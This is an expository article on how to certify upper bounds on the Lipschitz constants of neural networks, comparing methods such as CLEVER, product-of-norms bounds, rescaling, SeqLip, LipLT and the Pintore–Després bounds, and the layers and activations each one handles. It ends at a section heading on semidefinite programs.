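# Certifying Lipschitz constants of neural networks: the methods and the activations and layers each one allows

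## What a Lipschitz constant is and what counts as certifying it

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If a function has constant 5, a change of 0.01 in the input can change the output by at most 0.05. The Lipschitz constant of a neural network therefore measures how sensitive its output is to changes in the input in the worst case. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, lists uses for the constant including guaranteeing that small disturbances of the input cannot change the output much, regularising training, and building invertible networks.

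Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so most methods compute an upper bound instead. Proving the bound requires assumptions about the operations inside the network, so a method that works well on one architecture can be useless on another that differs by a single layer.

### Norms and domains

Distance between vectors depends on a norm, and the input and the output may use different ones. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For a function f on a domain X the constant is

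L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in X,

with the output norm above the line and the input norm below it ("sup" is the least upper bound, which is the maximum wherever a maximum exists). Many textbooks let any valid L count as "a" Lipschitz constant. Here the term means the smallest one, and anything larger is a bound on it.

A Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the choice of norm. For example, the function that sums the 784 pixel values of an MNIST handwritten digit has constant 1 if the input is measured in the ℓ1 norm, 28 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ∞. A bound is close to meaningless without its norms. The usual default is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm for both input and output.

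For an affine function f(x) = Wx + b, the bias b cancels in the difference, so f(x) − f(y) = W(x − y). The Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For Euclidean distance, this is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm.

A Lipschitz constant depends on the domain as much as on the norm. A global constant covers all possible inputs, while a local constant covers a stated region, such as a ball around one image. For example, the difference quotient of x², (x² − y²)/(x − y), equals x + y, so the function has a constant of 2r on the interval from −r to r but no finite global constant. The local constant also depends on where the region is. For a radius of 0.1, it is 0.2 around 0 and 20.2 around 10.

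Trained networks usually show a smaller gap. For one small network with 11 inputs, Splittgerber computed a global constant of 4.23. On a box extending 0.1 to either side of the origin in every coordinate, the constant was 3.32. It rose to 4.12 at 0.4 and reached the global value at 1. He also warns against confusing a local constant with the yes-or-no property "locally Lipschitz", which means that every point has some neighbourhood with a finite constant. The function x² is locally Lipschitz but has no global constant.

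### The Jacobian, and what replaces it at a kink

Comparing all pairs of inputs is impractical, but for smooth functions the Lipschitz constant can also be found from the derivatives at each point. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and J(x)v is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves from x in direction v. On a convex domain, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest operator norm of J(x) over the domain.

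The change f(y) − f(x) is the integral of J(x + t(y − x))(y − x) as t runs from 0 to 1. If no Jacobian on the segment from x to y has a norm above M, the integral has length at most M‖y − x‖, so L cannot be larger than the supremum of the Jacobian norm. L cannot be smaller either. At a point where the norm is at or near its supremum, a short enough step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most gives a difference quotient arbitrarily close to the norm at that point.

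When a network has a single output, its Jacobian is one row, the gradient. If the input is measured in the ℓp norm, the Jacobian's operator norm is the gradient's ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule. For example, the gradient of the pixel sum is 784 ones, whose ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are 1, 28 and 784.

Most networks, however, are not smooth. The most common activation, ReLU, returns max(0, x) and has a kink at 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. The Clarke Jacobian is defined at kinks too. At a given point, it is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the matrices that Jacobians converge to as differentiable points approach that point. For ReLU at 0, these limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval [0, 1]. Away from kinks, it contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

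Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the formula still holds with this replacement, for any choice of norms. A Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so the points where it isn't have zero volume. A norm on a convex hull is largest at one of the corners, each of which is a limit of ordinary Jacobians, so including the rest of the hull never raises the maximum. They state the theorem for any open domain, but their proof integrates along the segment between two points, which may leave the domain if it isn't convex, and then the result can fail. For example, let f be 0 on the interval (0, 1) and 1 on the interval (1.1, 2). Its derivative is 0 throughout, but two points close to the gap, one on each side, give a difference quotient close to 10. The theorem does hold on boxes and balls, the regions people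 mostly care about, because they are convex.

Software computes Jacobians by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule, and the chain rule can give wrong answers at kinks. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns 2 for the slope of the whole expression at that point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such failures occur only for a set of weights of measure zero. Random weights will practically never fall in that set, but examples written by hand often do.

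### Bounds and estimates

A certified bound is a number proved to be at least L. An estimate may be close to L, but it can be too high or too low, and most uses of the constant need a number that is at least L. If a guarantee assumes a constant of 3 and L is 4, the guarantee can be false. With a proved bound of 6, the guarantee holds but is weaker than it would be with 4.

Sampling cannot prove an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. On a convex domain, the norm of the Jacobian is at most L wherever the function is differentiable, so the largest sampled norm is only a lower bound on L, however many samples are taken. The function may be steepest in a small region that no sample hits.

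CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, tries to overcome this problem with statistics. It estimates the local Lipschitz constant, in a ball around one image, of the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score. In their experiments, they drew 1,024 random points in the ball, computed the gradient norm at each and kept the largest, then repeated this 500 times. By extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches of independent draws follow one of three families of distributions, provided they converge to a limit. Weng and colleagues fit the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end, and use the fitted upper end as their estimate of the local constant. Dividing the score difference at the image by this estimate gives the CLEVER score, an estimated distance within which no change to the image can make the rival class win.

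They concede that nobody knows how close a sampled maximum is to the true one, and the curve fitting does not fully solve this problem. The fit passed their statistical tests on nearly all images, but those tests use only the sampled maxima and give little evidence about steep regions that the sampling missed. In their own results on Inception-v3, an image classifier, between 15 and 25 per cent of images (depending on the target class) had a CLEVER score above the Euclidean distance at which a known attack succeeded. The estimated constant must have been too small for all of these images, since a score computed from the true constant could not exceed the distance of a successful attack. For the two other large classifiers they tested, the share was at most 4 per cent.

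Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. The function rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, which barely changes images with 8-bit pixels. Because a true staircase has jumps, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so he replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. As the ramps get narrower, they get steeper, and a random point is less likely to fall on one. The real constant grows without limit while nearly all the sampled gradients are zero, so CLEVER gives the network a very high robustness score. Goodfellow concludes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." A reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), reports experiments in which CLEVER handles networks with non-differentiable input transformations, including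 the staircase. These results address Goodfellow's example but don't prove that CLEVER works for transformations that haven't been tested.

Jordan and Dimakis measured how far off such estimates are on networks that were not designed to fool them, using their own method to compute the exact constants of small ReLU networks. On networks that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, the largest gradient norm in a random sample was on average 42 per cent below the true constant, and CLEVER's estimate was 37 per cent below. On networks trained on synthetic data, random sampling was 33 per cent too low and CLEVER was 28 per cent too high, so CLEVER can err in either direction. A certified upper bound is never too low, but it can be very loose. The crudest one in the comparison, built from the norms of the layers, was about eleven times the true constant on the synthetic data.

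In *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) built ReLU networks whose constant is exactly 1. They align the direction that each weight matrix stretches most with that of the next matrix, and keep its entries non-negative after each layer so that ReLU does not change it. They call a bound "true" if it cannot fall on the wrong side of the constant, and "false" if it is meant to fall on the right side but might not. Random search over pairs of inputs gives a true lower bound, but on their networks this bound got worse as the number of inputs grew.

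A method with a sound proof can also return an invalid bound if the computation goes wrong. Splittgerber ran LipSDP, which gets its upper bound by solving a convex optimisation problem, on a network whose exact Lipschitz constant he had computed as 10,802. One variant of the method returned 5,895, and he reports that the optimisation did not properly converge in that case. LipSDP's theorem guarantees an upper bound only for numbers that satisfy the constraints.

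### The operations inside a network

Proofs about neural networks proceed one operation at a time, and nearly every operation in a modern architecture can be treated as one of a few kinds.

| Operation | Examples | Jacobian | Euclidean constant over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | fully connected layer, convolution, average pooling | a fixed matrix | its spectral norm |
| One-variable activation | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | diagonal, one slope per value | the steepest slope: 1, 1 and 1/4 |
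| Activation on a group of values | MaxMin, max pooling, softmax | one block per group | 1 for MaxMin, 1/2 for softmax |
| Product of computed values | xy | (y, x) | none |
| Quotient of computed values | x/y | (1/y, −x/y²) | none |

The constants for sigmoid and softmax come from the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). It corrects earlier papers that gave 1 for both, which is a valid bound but not the smallest.

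MaxMin sorts the values in each pair, so its Jacobian either leaves a pair alone or swaps it. Neither changes the length of a vector, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. But a swap makes the Jacobian non-diagonal, so an argument that treats each neuron separately does not apply to MaxMin. In softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, each weight depends on every score.

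Multiplication deserves a closer look, because the word covers two very different operations. In 3x one factor is a weight. It may have come out of training, but at the time of certification it is a fixed number, and 3x − 3x′ = 3(x − x′) holds for all inputs. In xy both factors depend on the input, and the difference is

xy − x′y′ = y(x − x′) + x′(y − y′).

The values y and x′ now multiply the changes, and they can be arbitrarily large, so a product has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole plane. If an earlier step of the proof shows that both factors stay between −B and B, the constant on that square is √2·B. Bounding only the factors' slopes, and not their values, gives no Lipschitz constant for the product. Division also requires the proof to keep the denominator away from zero, because the slopes of x/y grow without limit as y approaches 0, even when x and y are bounded.

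Whether a method can find a finite Lipschitz constant for an operation can depend on whether it treats the operation as one step or several. The activation Swish, x·sigmoid(x), has a slope that never exceeds about 1.1 in absolute value, so it has a finite constant over an unbounded domain when treated as a function of one variable. A method that treats it as a multiplication ignores the fact that both factors depend on the same x, and multiplication has no finite constant over an unbounded domain. Softmax as a whole also has a finite constant, but of the exponentials, sum and division that make it up, only the sum has one over all the inputs it accepts.

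### A running example

A very small network is enough to tell the methods apart:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x).

The network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has one input and two hidden neurons, with weights 2 and 1. For x ≥ 0 its value is 2x − x = x, and for x < 0 both terms are 0, so f(x) = ReLU(x). Any two distinct positive inputs give a quotient |f(x) − f(y)|/|x − y| of 1, and no pair gives a larger one, so the true global constant is 1. The local constant is 1 on any interval that contains positive numbers and 0 on any other interval.

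The cancellation causes the difficulty. The first branch alone has slope 2 for positive inputs, and the second branch, which switches on at the same point, reduces the total slope. A proof that lets the two neurons switch independently must allow for on/off combinations that never occur.

The example is one of the exceptional networks on which the chain rule can give wrong values, because both neurons have their kink at 0. The Clarke Jacobian of f at 0 is the interval [0, 1], but the chain rule allows every value from −1 to 2 if each ReLU's slope can be chosen freely between 0 and 1. PyTorch's convention returns 0 here, which is harmless, but a method that searches over all the choices would find 2.

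### Why a method may reject a layer

When a method cannot handle a network, the cause may be one of the network's layers, the method's proof or its implementation, and the remedy depends on which.

Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant on the domain in question. Over all inputs, this is true of the product xy and of dot-product self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to mix information between positions in a text. Luo and colleagues point this out for self-attention, citing a theorem by Kim and colleagues. No global method can certify a finite constant for such a layer, so one has to change the layer or restrict the inputs to a bounded region, on which several published bounds for attention exist.

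Other layers have a finite Lipschitz constant but lack a property that the method's proof uses, so certifying them requires a new proof or a different method. Tanh, for example, has constant 1, but Splittgerber's exact method does not apply to tanh networks. Its proof divides the input space into finitely many polyhedra on each of which the network is affine, and a network with tanh has no such division. Similarly, the gradient rule in Weng and colleagues assumes continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU, so they proved a separate lemma for ReLU using one-sided directional derivatives.

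Sometimes a method's mathematics covers a layer that its program has no rule for. Splittgerber's theorem holds for every continuous piecewise-linear network. A convolution is affine, and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, keeps a piecewise-linear network piecewise linear, so the theorem covers both. Splittgerber leaves them to future work, as a relatively straightforward extension. A user could write the convolution out as one large matrix and treat it as a fully connected layer, but this would lose the sparsity that Splittgerber expects any version of practical size to need.

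## Bounds built from the norms of the layers

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives the simplest certified bound. It requires computing about one matrix norm per layer and works for any layer with a finite constant, but the result is often far above the network's true constant. Several refinements reduce this gap using only matrix norms.

### The product bound

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant A and g has constant B. Then for any x and y,

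‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ B‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ BA‖x − y‖,

so the constant of the composition g(f(x)) is at most BA. Applying this rule layer by layer to a network with weight matrices W₀, …, W_ℓ and activations with constants s₁, …, s_ℓ gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ · s_ℓ · ‖W_{ℓ−1}‖ · … · s₁ · ‖W₀‖.

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) traces the bound to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which also drew attention to adversarial examples. Later papers call the bound "naive", "trivial" or "worst".

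The proof requires only that the norm used for one layer's output is also used for the next layer's input, and that each layer has a finite Lipschitz constant on the values that can reach it. It therefore allows activations that act on several values at once, such as MaxMin and softmax. It also allows a product of two computed values if an earlier step of the proof has bounded both factors.

Networks with branches need two more rules. If two branches have constants A and B, the sum of their outputs has a constant of at most A + B, so a residual block x + φ(x) has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. Concatenating the outputs instead gives a bound of √(A² + B²) in the Euclidean norm and max(A, B) in the ℓ∞ norm.

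Luo and colleagues extend these rules to any network without loops whose branches meet by addition. Their bound multiplies the constants along each path from input to output, then adds the products. Ten residual blocks in a row have 1,024 such paths. Since every path runs through the points between blocks, one can also bound each block separately and multiply the ten results. This takes much less computation and gives the same bound if each block's bound is the sum over its own paths. For two blocks, (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, which is the sum over all four paths. The block-by-block bound is tighter only if some block has a better bound than the sum over its paths, though Luo and colleagues describe it as significantly tighter.

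Such better bounds do exist, because the addition rule ignores cancellation between branches. One layer that Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* is

x − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The addition rule bounds the Lipschitz constant of the residual layer x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²)W ReLU(Wᵀx + b) by 1 + 2 = 3. The layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)WDWᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, each 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of WDWᵀ lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm is at most 1, and so is the layer's Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

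### Activations, pooling and batch normalisation

A one-variable activation that acts on each entry separately has a constant equal to its steepest slope, in every ℓp norm. The slope of the sigmoid σ is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), a product of two positive numbers that add up to 1. It is largest when both are 1/2, which gives 1/4. On a network with five sigmoid layers, using the older value of 1 instead inflates the product bound by a factor of 1,024. Luo and colleagues give these constants:

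| Activation | Formula | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(αx, x) | the larger of 1 and α |
| ELU | x for x > 0, otherwise α(eˣ − 1) | the larger of 1 and α |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/4 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 1 |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | about 1.1 |
| GELU | x times the normal distribution function at x | about 1.13 |

To four decimals the maxima for Swish and GELU are 1.0998 and 1.1289, so the rounded figures err on the safe side.

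Average pooling replaces each window of values with its mean. It is affine, and if the windows do not overlap and each holds n values, its spectral norm is 1/√n, or 1/2 for windows of 2 × 2 pixels. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap, but overlap can raise it. For example, on a 3 × 3 image with 2 × 2 windows that move one pixel at a time, the centre pixel belongs to all four windows. If it is the brightest pixel, raising it by 1 raises all four outputs by 1, so the output moves a Euclidean distance of 2. In general, the Euclidean constant is at most √k if no pixel belongs to more than k windows.

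Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel of a layer's output:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(v + ε) + β.

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and v are the mean and variance of the channel over the current batch of examples, so they depend on the input. At inference, the software replaces them with averages stored during training. Every number in the formula except x is then fixed, so the operation is affine, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(v + ε) over the channels. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current input even at inference, so it is not affine.

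Merging a batch normalisation with the adjacent affine layer before taking norms can tighten the Lipschitz bound and never loosens it, since ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖. Pintore and Després do the same with average pooling when another affine layer follows it directly.

### Computing the norm of a layer

In the ℓ1 norm, the operator norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values, and in the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest row sum. Both take only additions, while the spectral norm takes more computation. For large layers, most software estimates the spectral norm by power iteration.

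Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th singular direction by the square of the i-th singular value, so the direction that W stretches most comes to dominate. The estimate of ‖W‖ is ‖Wv‖, which approaches ‖W‖ from below because ‖W‖ is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all unit vectors. If the starting vector has almost no component along the top direction, the estimate can stay near the second-largest singular value for many rounds. Because these estimates can be too low, their product is not a certified bound.

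Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW and then repeatedly squares the result. After m steps, each singular value σ of W becomes σ to the power 2ᵐ. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest singular value. The 2ᵐ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on ‖W‖ at every step.

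The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has norm 2. Power iteration from a vector with equal components gives 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997, while Gram iteration gives 2.236, then 2.031, then 2.001. In exact arithmetic, ten steps of Gram iteration come within 0.23 per cent of the true norm for any matrix of rank 100.

A convolution is affine, but its matrix is very large. Power iteration avoids building the matrix because it only applies the convolution and its transpose. For an upper bound, it helps to assume that the filter wraps around at the edges of the image. The Fourier transform then splits the large matrix into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The norm of the convolution is the largest norm among these small matrices. Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to them.

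Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. A zero-padded convolution is the same as adding a border of zeros, applying a wrap-around convolution to the larger image and cropping the result. Padding and cropping each have a norm of at most 1, so the norm of the zero-padded convolution is at most that of the larger wrap-around convolution.

The norm of a convolution can be larger than the norm of its stored filter weights, so the norm of the weights is not a valid upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant. For example, the one-dimensional filter (1, 2, 1) has Euclidean norm √6, about 2.45, but it multiplies a constant signal by 4.

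### The running example and diagonal rescaling

The running example f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has a first weight matrix with entries 2 and 1 and a second with entries 1 and −1. Their spectral norms are √5 and √2, and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product bound is √10, about 3.16. The true constant is 1.

Part of the gap comes from how the weights are written down. For any positive λ, ReLU(λx) = λReLU(x), so dividing the weights into a neuron by λ and multiplying the weights out of it by λ leaves the function unchanged. It does change the norms. With factors λ₁ and λ₂ for the two neurons, the square of the product bound becomes

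(4/λ₁² + 1/λ₂²)(λ₁² + λ₂²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at least (2 + 1)² = 9, and it equals 9 when λ₁² = 2λ₂². The best rescaling therefore gives a bound of 3. This is the sum of the two branches' slopes, 2 and 1, even though the network subtracts one branch from the other.

Kuang and colleagues prove that rescaling can also make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. They do this by increasing the λ of a single neuron.

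The bound from rescaling also holds for activations other than ReLU. With tanh, moving a factor from one layer to the next would change the function, but the proof only requires rescaling the Jacobian, W₁DW₀, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. For any diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries, Λ⁻¹DΛ = D, so the Jacobian equals (W₁Λ)D(Λ⁻¹W₀) and its norm is at most ‖W₁Λ‖‖Λ⁻¹W₀‖ times the steepest slope. With MaxMin, D can swap the two entries in a pair, so the argument works only if both neurons in the pair share the same factor.

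Kuang and colleagues tried rescaling on a ReLU network with three weight matrices and hidden layers of width 100, trained on MNIST to at least 97 per cent test accuracy. They used a standard optimiser to search for the factors that minimise the product, and compared the resulting bound with the one from ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming.

| Bound | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | not reported |
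| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved 54 per cent of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Every set of positive factors gives a valid bound, so a bound from a search stopped early is looser but still holds. The comparison covers a single network whose exact constant is unknown, and Kuang and colleagues did not run the slower LipSDP on it. They say the difference between rescaling and the semidefinite methods nearly disappears with an adaptive training optimiser, but give no figures.

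### What rescaling cannot repair

Kuang and colleagues prove that the product is exact for an activation followed by an affine layer, and for nearly all square affine layers followed by an activation. The product can be loose when an activation stands between two affine layers, the minimum a network needs to approximate arbitrary functions. Even then, it equals the true constant on the aligned test networks that Piat and colleagues built.

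In ordinary networks, the layers rarely line up like this. Kuang and colleagues cite published gaps from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰. They also give small constructions that isolate the causes.

The product bound can be loose when a network has a dead neuron, meaning a neuron whose output is the same for every input. For example, if y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always 0 because y is never negative. The true constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is a million. Rescaling doesn't help, because each layer has only one neuron and the factors cancel. A tighter bound requires proving that y is never negative, which can't be done from the norms because they contain no information about the range of a value.

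Biases can cause the same problem. Consider an even number d of ReLU neurons that each receive x plus a bias, and whose outputs the last layer adds with alternating signs. Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If the biases are all equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the paired neurons switch on at different points, and the slope between −1 and 1 has size d/2. The two networks differ only in their biases, so any method that leaves biases out, as the product bound does, must return at least d/2 for both.

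### Sharper bounds without a semidefinite solver

For one-variable activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the Jacobian at any point has the form

W_ℓ D_ℓ W_{ℓ−1} … D₁ W₀,

where each D is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Let K be the largest norm this expression can take when all the entries of the D matrices vary freely. K is a certified bound, because the true slopes are among the choices. The maximum always occurs with every entry at 0 or 1, so one could in principle try all combinations, but their number doubles with every neuron.

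In the running example, K is 2, which comes from treating the first neuron as on and the second as off. In the dead-neuron example, K is still a million. When the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the refinements below are all upper bounds on K, so none of them can give a bound smaller than K.

**SeqLip**, which Virmaux and Scaman published in 2018, breaks the search into one part per hidden layer. As Pintore and Després set it out, the method writes each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values. It then gives the square root of Σ to the activation on either side. (The first and last matrices have only one neighbour and keep all of theirs.) The bound is the product, over the hidden layers, of the largest norm of

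Σ_{i+1}^{1/2} V_{i+1}ᵀ D U_i Σ_i^{1/2}

over all choices of D. It improves on the plain product when the direction that one layer stretches most is not the one that the next layer stretches most. The number of combinations is now exponential in the width of a layer and no longer in the size of the whole network. That is still too many for layers of normal width, so Virmaux and Scaman approximate the maxima. But a search that has not covered every combination may miss the largest norm, and the result is then an estimate rather than a certified bound.

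**Averaged operators** are the basis of a bound from Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*. An activation R is α-averaged if

R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x)

for some Q with a constant of at most 1. ReLU is the average of x and |x|, so its α is 1/2. Substituting this form for every activation and multiplying out gives a sum. In each term, some activations have become the identity, so the matrices on either side of them multiply together before one takes the norm. For three weight matrices and ReLU, the bound is

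¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

The last term is a quarter of the product bound, and the others are usually smaller because multiplying the matrices before taking norms lets their entries cancel.

A one-variable activation is α-averaged when its slopes lie between 1 − 2α and 1. Tanh qualifies with α = 1/2. Combettes and Pesquet find an α of about 0.546 for Swish, after scaling it by 10/11 to bring its Lipschitz constant below 1. Sine and the absolute value have slopes down to −1, so their α is 1 and the bound falls back to the plain product. The proof also covers activations that mix several values, provided they are α-averaged. Sorting a whole vector qualifies only with α = 1, so the bound for sorting networks is also the plain product.

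**LipLT**, from Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, starts from a layer with a residual connection, Hx + Gφ(Wx). The activation φ acts on one variable at a time and has slopes between α and β, with α ≥ 0. (This α is a slope, not the averaging constant above.) LipLT subtracts the middle slope (α + β)/2 from the activation and adds the corresponding linear term to H. What remains of the activation has slopes between −(β − α)/2 and (β − α)/2, so the constant is at most

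‖H + ((α + β)/2)GW‖ + ((β − α)/2)‖G‖‖W‖.

By the triangle inequality, the first term is at most ‖H‖ + ((α + β)/2)‖G‖‖W‖. Adding the second term gives ‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖, the bound from the addition and composition rules, so the LipLT bound is never larger than that one.

For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipLT, bounds each layer in turn, using the bounds for all earlier layers. For a plain ReLU network, expanding this recursion gives exactly the sum of Combettes and Pesquet. That sum has 2^ℓ terms for ℓ hidden layers, but many terms share factors, so the number of norms the recursion has to compute is only about ℓ². LipLT also handles residual connections directly.

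Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipLT on convolutional networks that they had trained with LipLT bounds as part of the loss. On MNIST, the average bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores was 64.1, against 266.1 from the product of the layers' norms. The training probably favoured LipLT in this comparison. Their implementation also estimates the norms by power iteration, so the theorem certifies the reported numbers only up to the error in those estimates.

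**Pintore and Després** work in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, where replacing every entry of a matrix with its absolute value doesn't change the matrix's norm. In the Euclidean norm, it can. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has norm √2, but changing the −1 to 1 raises the norm to 2. For one-variable activations with slopes between 0 and 1, their simpler bound, K₃, is the norm of |W_ℓ| … |W₀|, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. Each entry of this product multiplies the absolute weights along each path from one input to one output, then adds the results over all such paths.

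K₃ doesn't change under diagonal rescaling. In the ℓ∞ norm, it equals the smallest bound that rescaling can give the plain product, so there is no need to search for the best rescaling. The plain product reaches this value if each neuron is rescaled, starting from the first layer, so that the absolute values of its incoming weights sum to 1.

Their sharper bound, K₄, combines absolute values with the sum of Combettes and Pesquet. With three weight matrices, for example, it replaces the term ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ with ‖|W₃W₂||W₁|‖. In these two norms, K₄ is never larger than K₃ or the bound from averaged operators.

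Convolutions and average pooling need no new theory. For max pooling, Pintore and Després use max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|, which has the same form as ReLU, and apply it repeatedly for larger windows. This decomposition gives the correct constant of 1 for the maximum of n numbers in the ℓ1 norm, but it gives 2^((n−1)/2) in the Euclidean norm, or 2.83 for a 2 × 2 window.

The refinements compare as follows on the running example:

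| Method | Activations for which the refinement gains | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product | none needed: any layer with a finite constant | 3.16 |
| Best rescaling | one-variable | 3 |
| SeqLip, exact search | one-variable, slopes from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Combettes and Pesquet | averaged with α below 1 | 2.08 |
| LipLT | one-variable, slopes from α ≥ 0 to β | 2.08 |
| Pintore and Després, K₃ | one-variable, slopes from 0 to 1 | 3 |
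| Pintore and Després, K₄ | one-variable, slopes from 0 to 1 | 2 |

The 2.08 is half the sum of √10 and 1, where 1 is the norm of the product of the two matrices. Rescaling first would lower it to 2 as well.

Pintore and Després also compared the bounds on 1,000 small ReLU networks with random weights, in the ℓ∞ norm. As a share of the product bound, K₄ averaged 0.29, SeqLip 0.33, the bound from averaged operators 0.45 and K₃ 0.55. K, which they could compute because the networks had only 16 hidden neurons, averaged 0.14. Even K₄, the best of these bounds, was therefore about twice as large as K, which can itself exceed the true constant.

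These bounds also depend on how a function is written. Pintore and Després built deep ReLU networks that approximate x² on [0, 1], using two different formulas for the same building block. With one formula, K₄ was exact at the depths they checked, while the product, SeqLip and averaged-operator bounds grew exponentially with depth. With the other, K₄ grew linearly and all the other bounds grew exponentially.

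### The product as a training constraint

A loose bound is less of a problem if training can tighten it. Networks usually have many weight settings that compute nearly the same function, and penalizing the product of the layer norms pushes training towards those with a small bound. Kuang and colleagues prove a version of this for networks without activations whose layers multiply to the identity. The product bound reaches its minimum of 1, which is also the true Lipschitz constant, exactly when each layer stretches all directions equally. For networks with activations, they report experiments but no such theorem.

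Their training method adds a multiple of the product bound to the loss, and regularly raises the multiplier if the bound is above its target or lowers it if the bound is below. They combine it with an activation that turns each value v into the pair (cos v, sin v). The two slopes are −sin v and cos v, whose squares sum to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change and no neuron can be dead. It also makes biases unnecessary inside the network, because sin(v + b) = sin b · cos v + cos b · sin v. If two such neurons cancel, their combined weights are zero, and so is the norm.

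An experiment on MNIST compared the cosine–sine network with four kinds of ReLU network whose layers satisfy a given bound by construction. The cosine–sine network had the lowest training loss at seven of ten target bounds between 10 and 100. All methods reached a test accuracy between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent at every target, so the differences in training loss had little practical effect on this task.

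The activation matters at least as much as the product. Kuang and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with the same penalty and compared it with Sandwich, one of the four ReLU designs. The ordinary network's loss was higher at the seven tightest of the ten targets, by a factor of up to 8.5, and slightly lower at the three loosest. In a second experiment, they trained networks to compress and reconstruct MNIST images with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. The cosine–sine network's training error was 12 to 24 per cent below that of principal component analysis, the best possible affine method. The ReLU network with the same penalty did not beat principal component analysis at any of the five sizes they tried.

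## Semidefinite programs for slope-restricted activations

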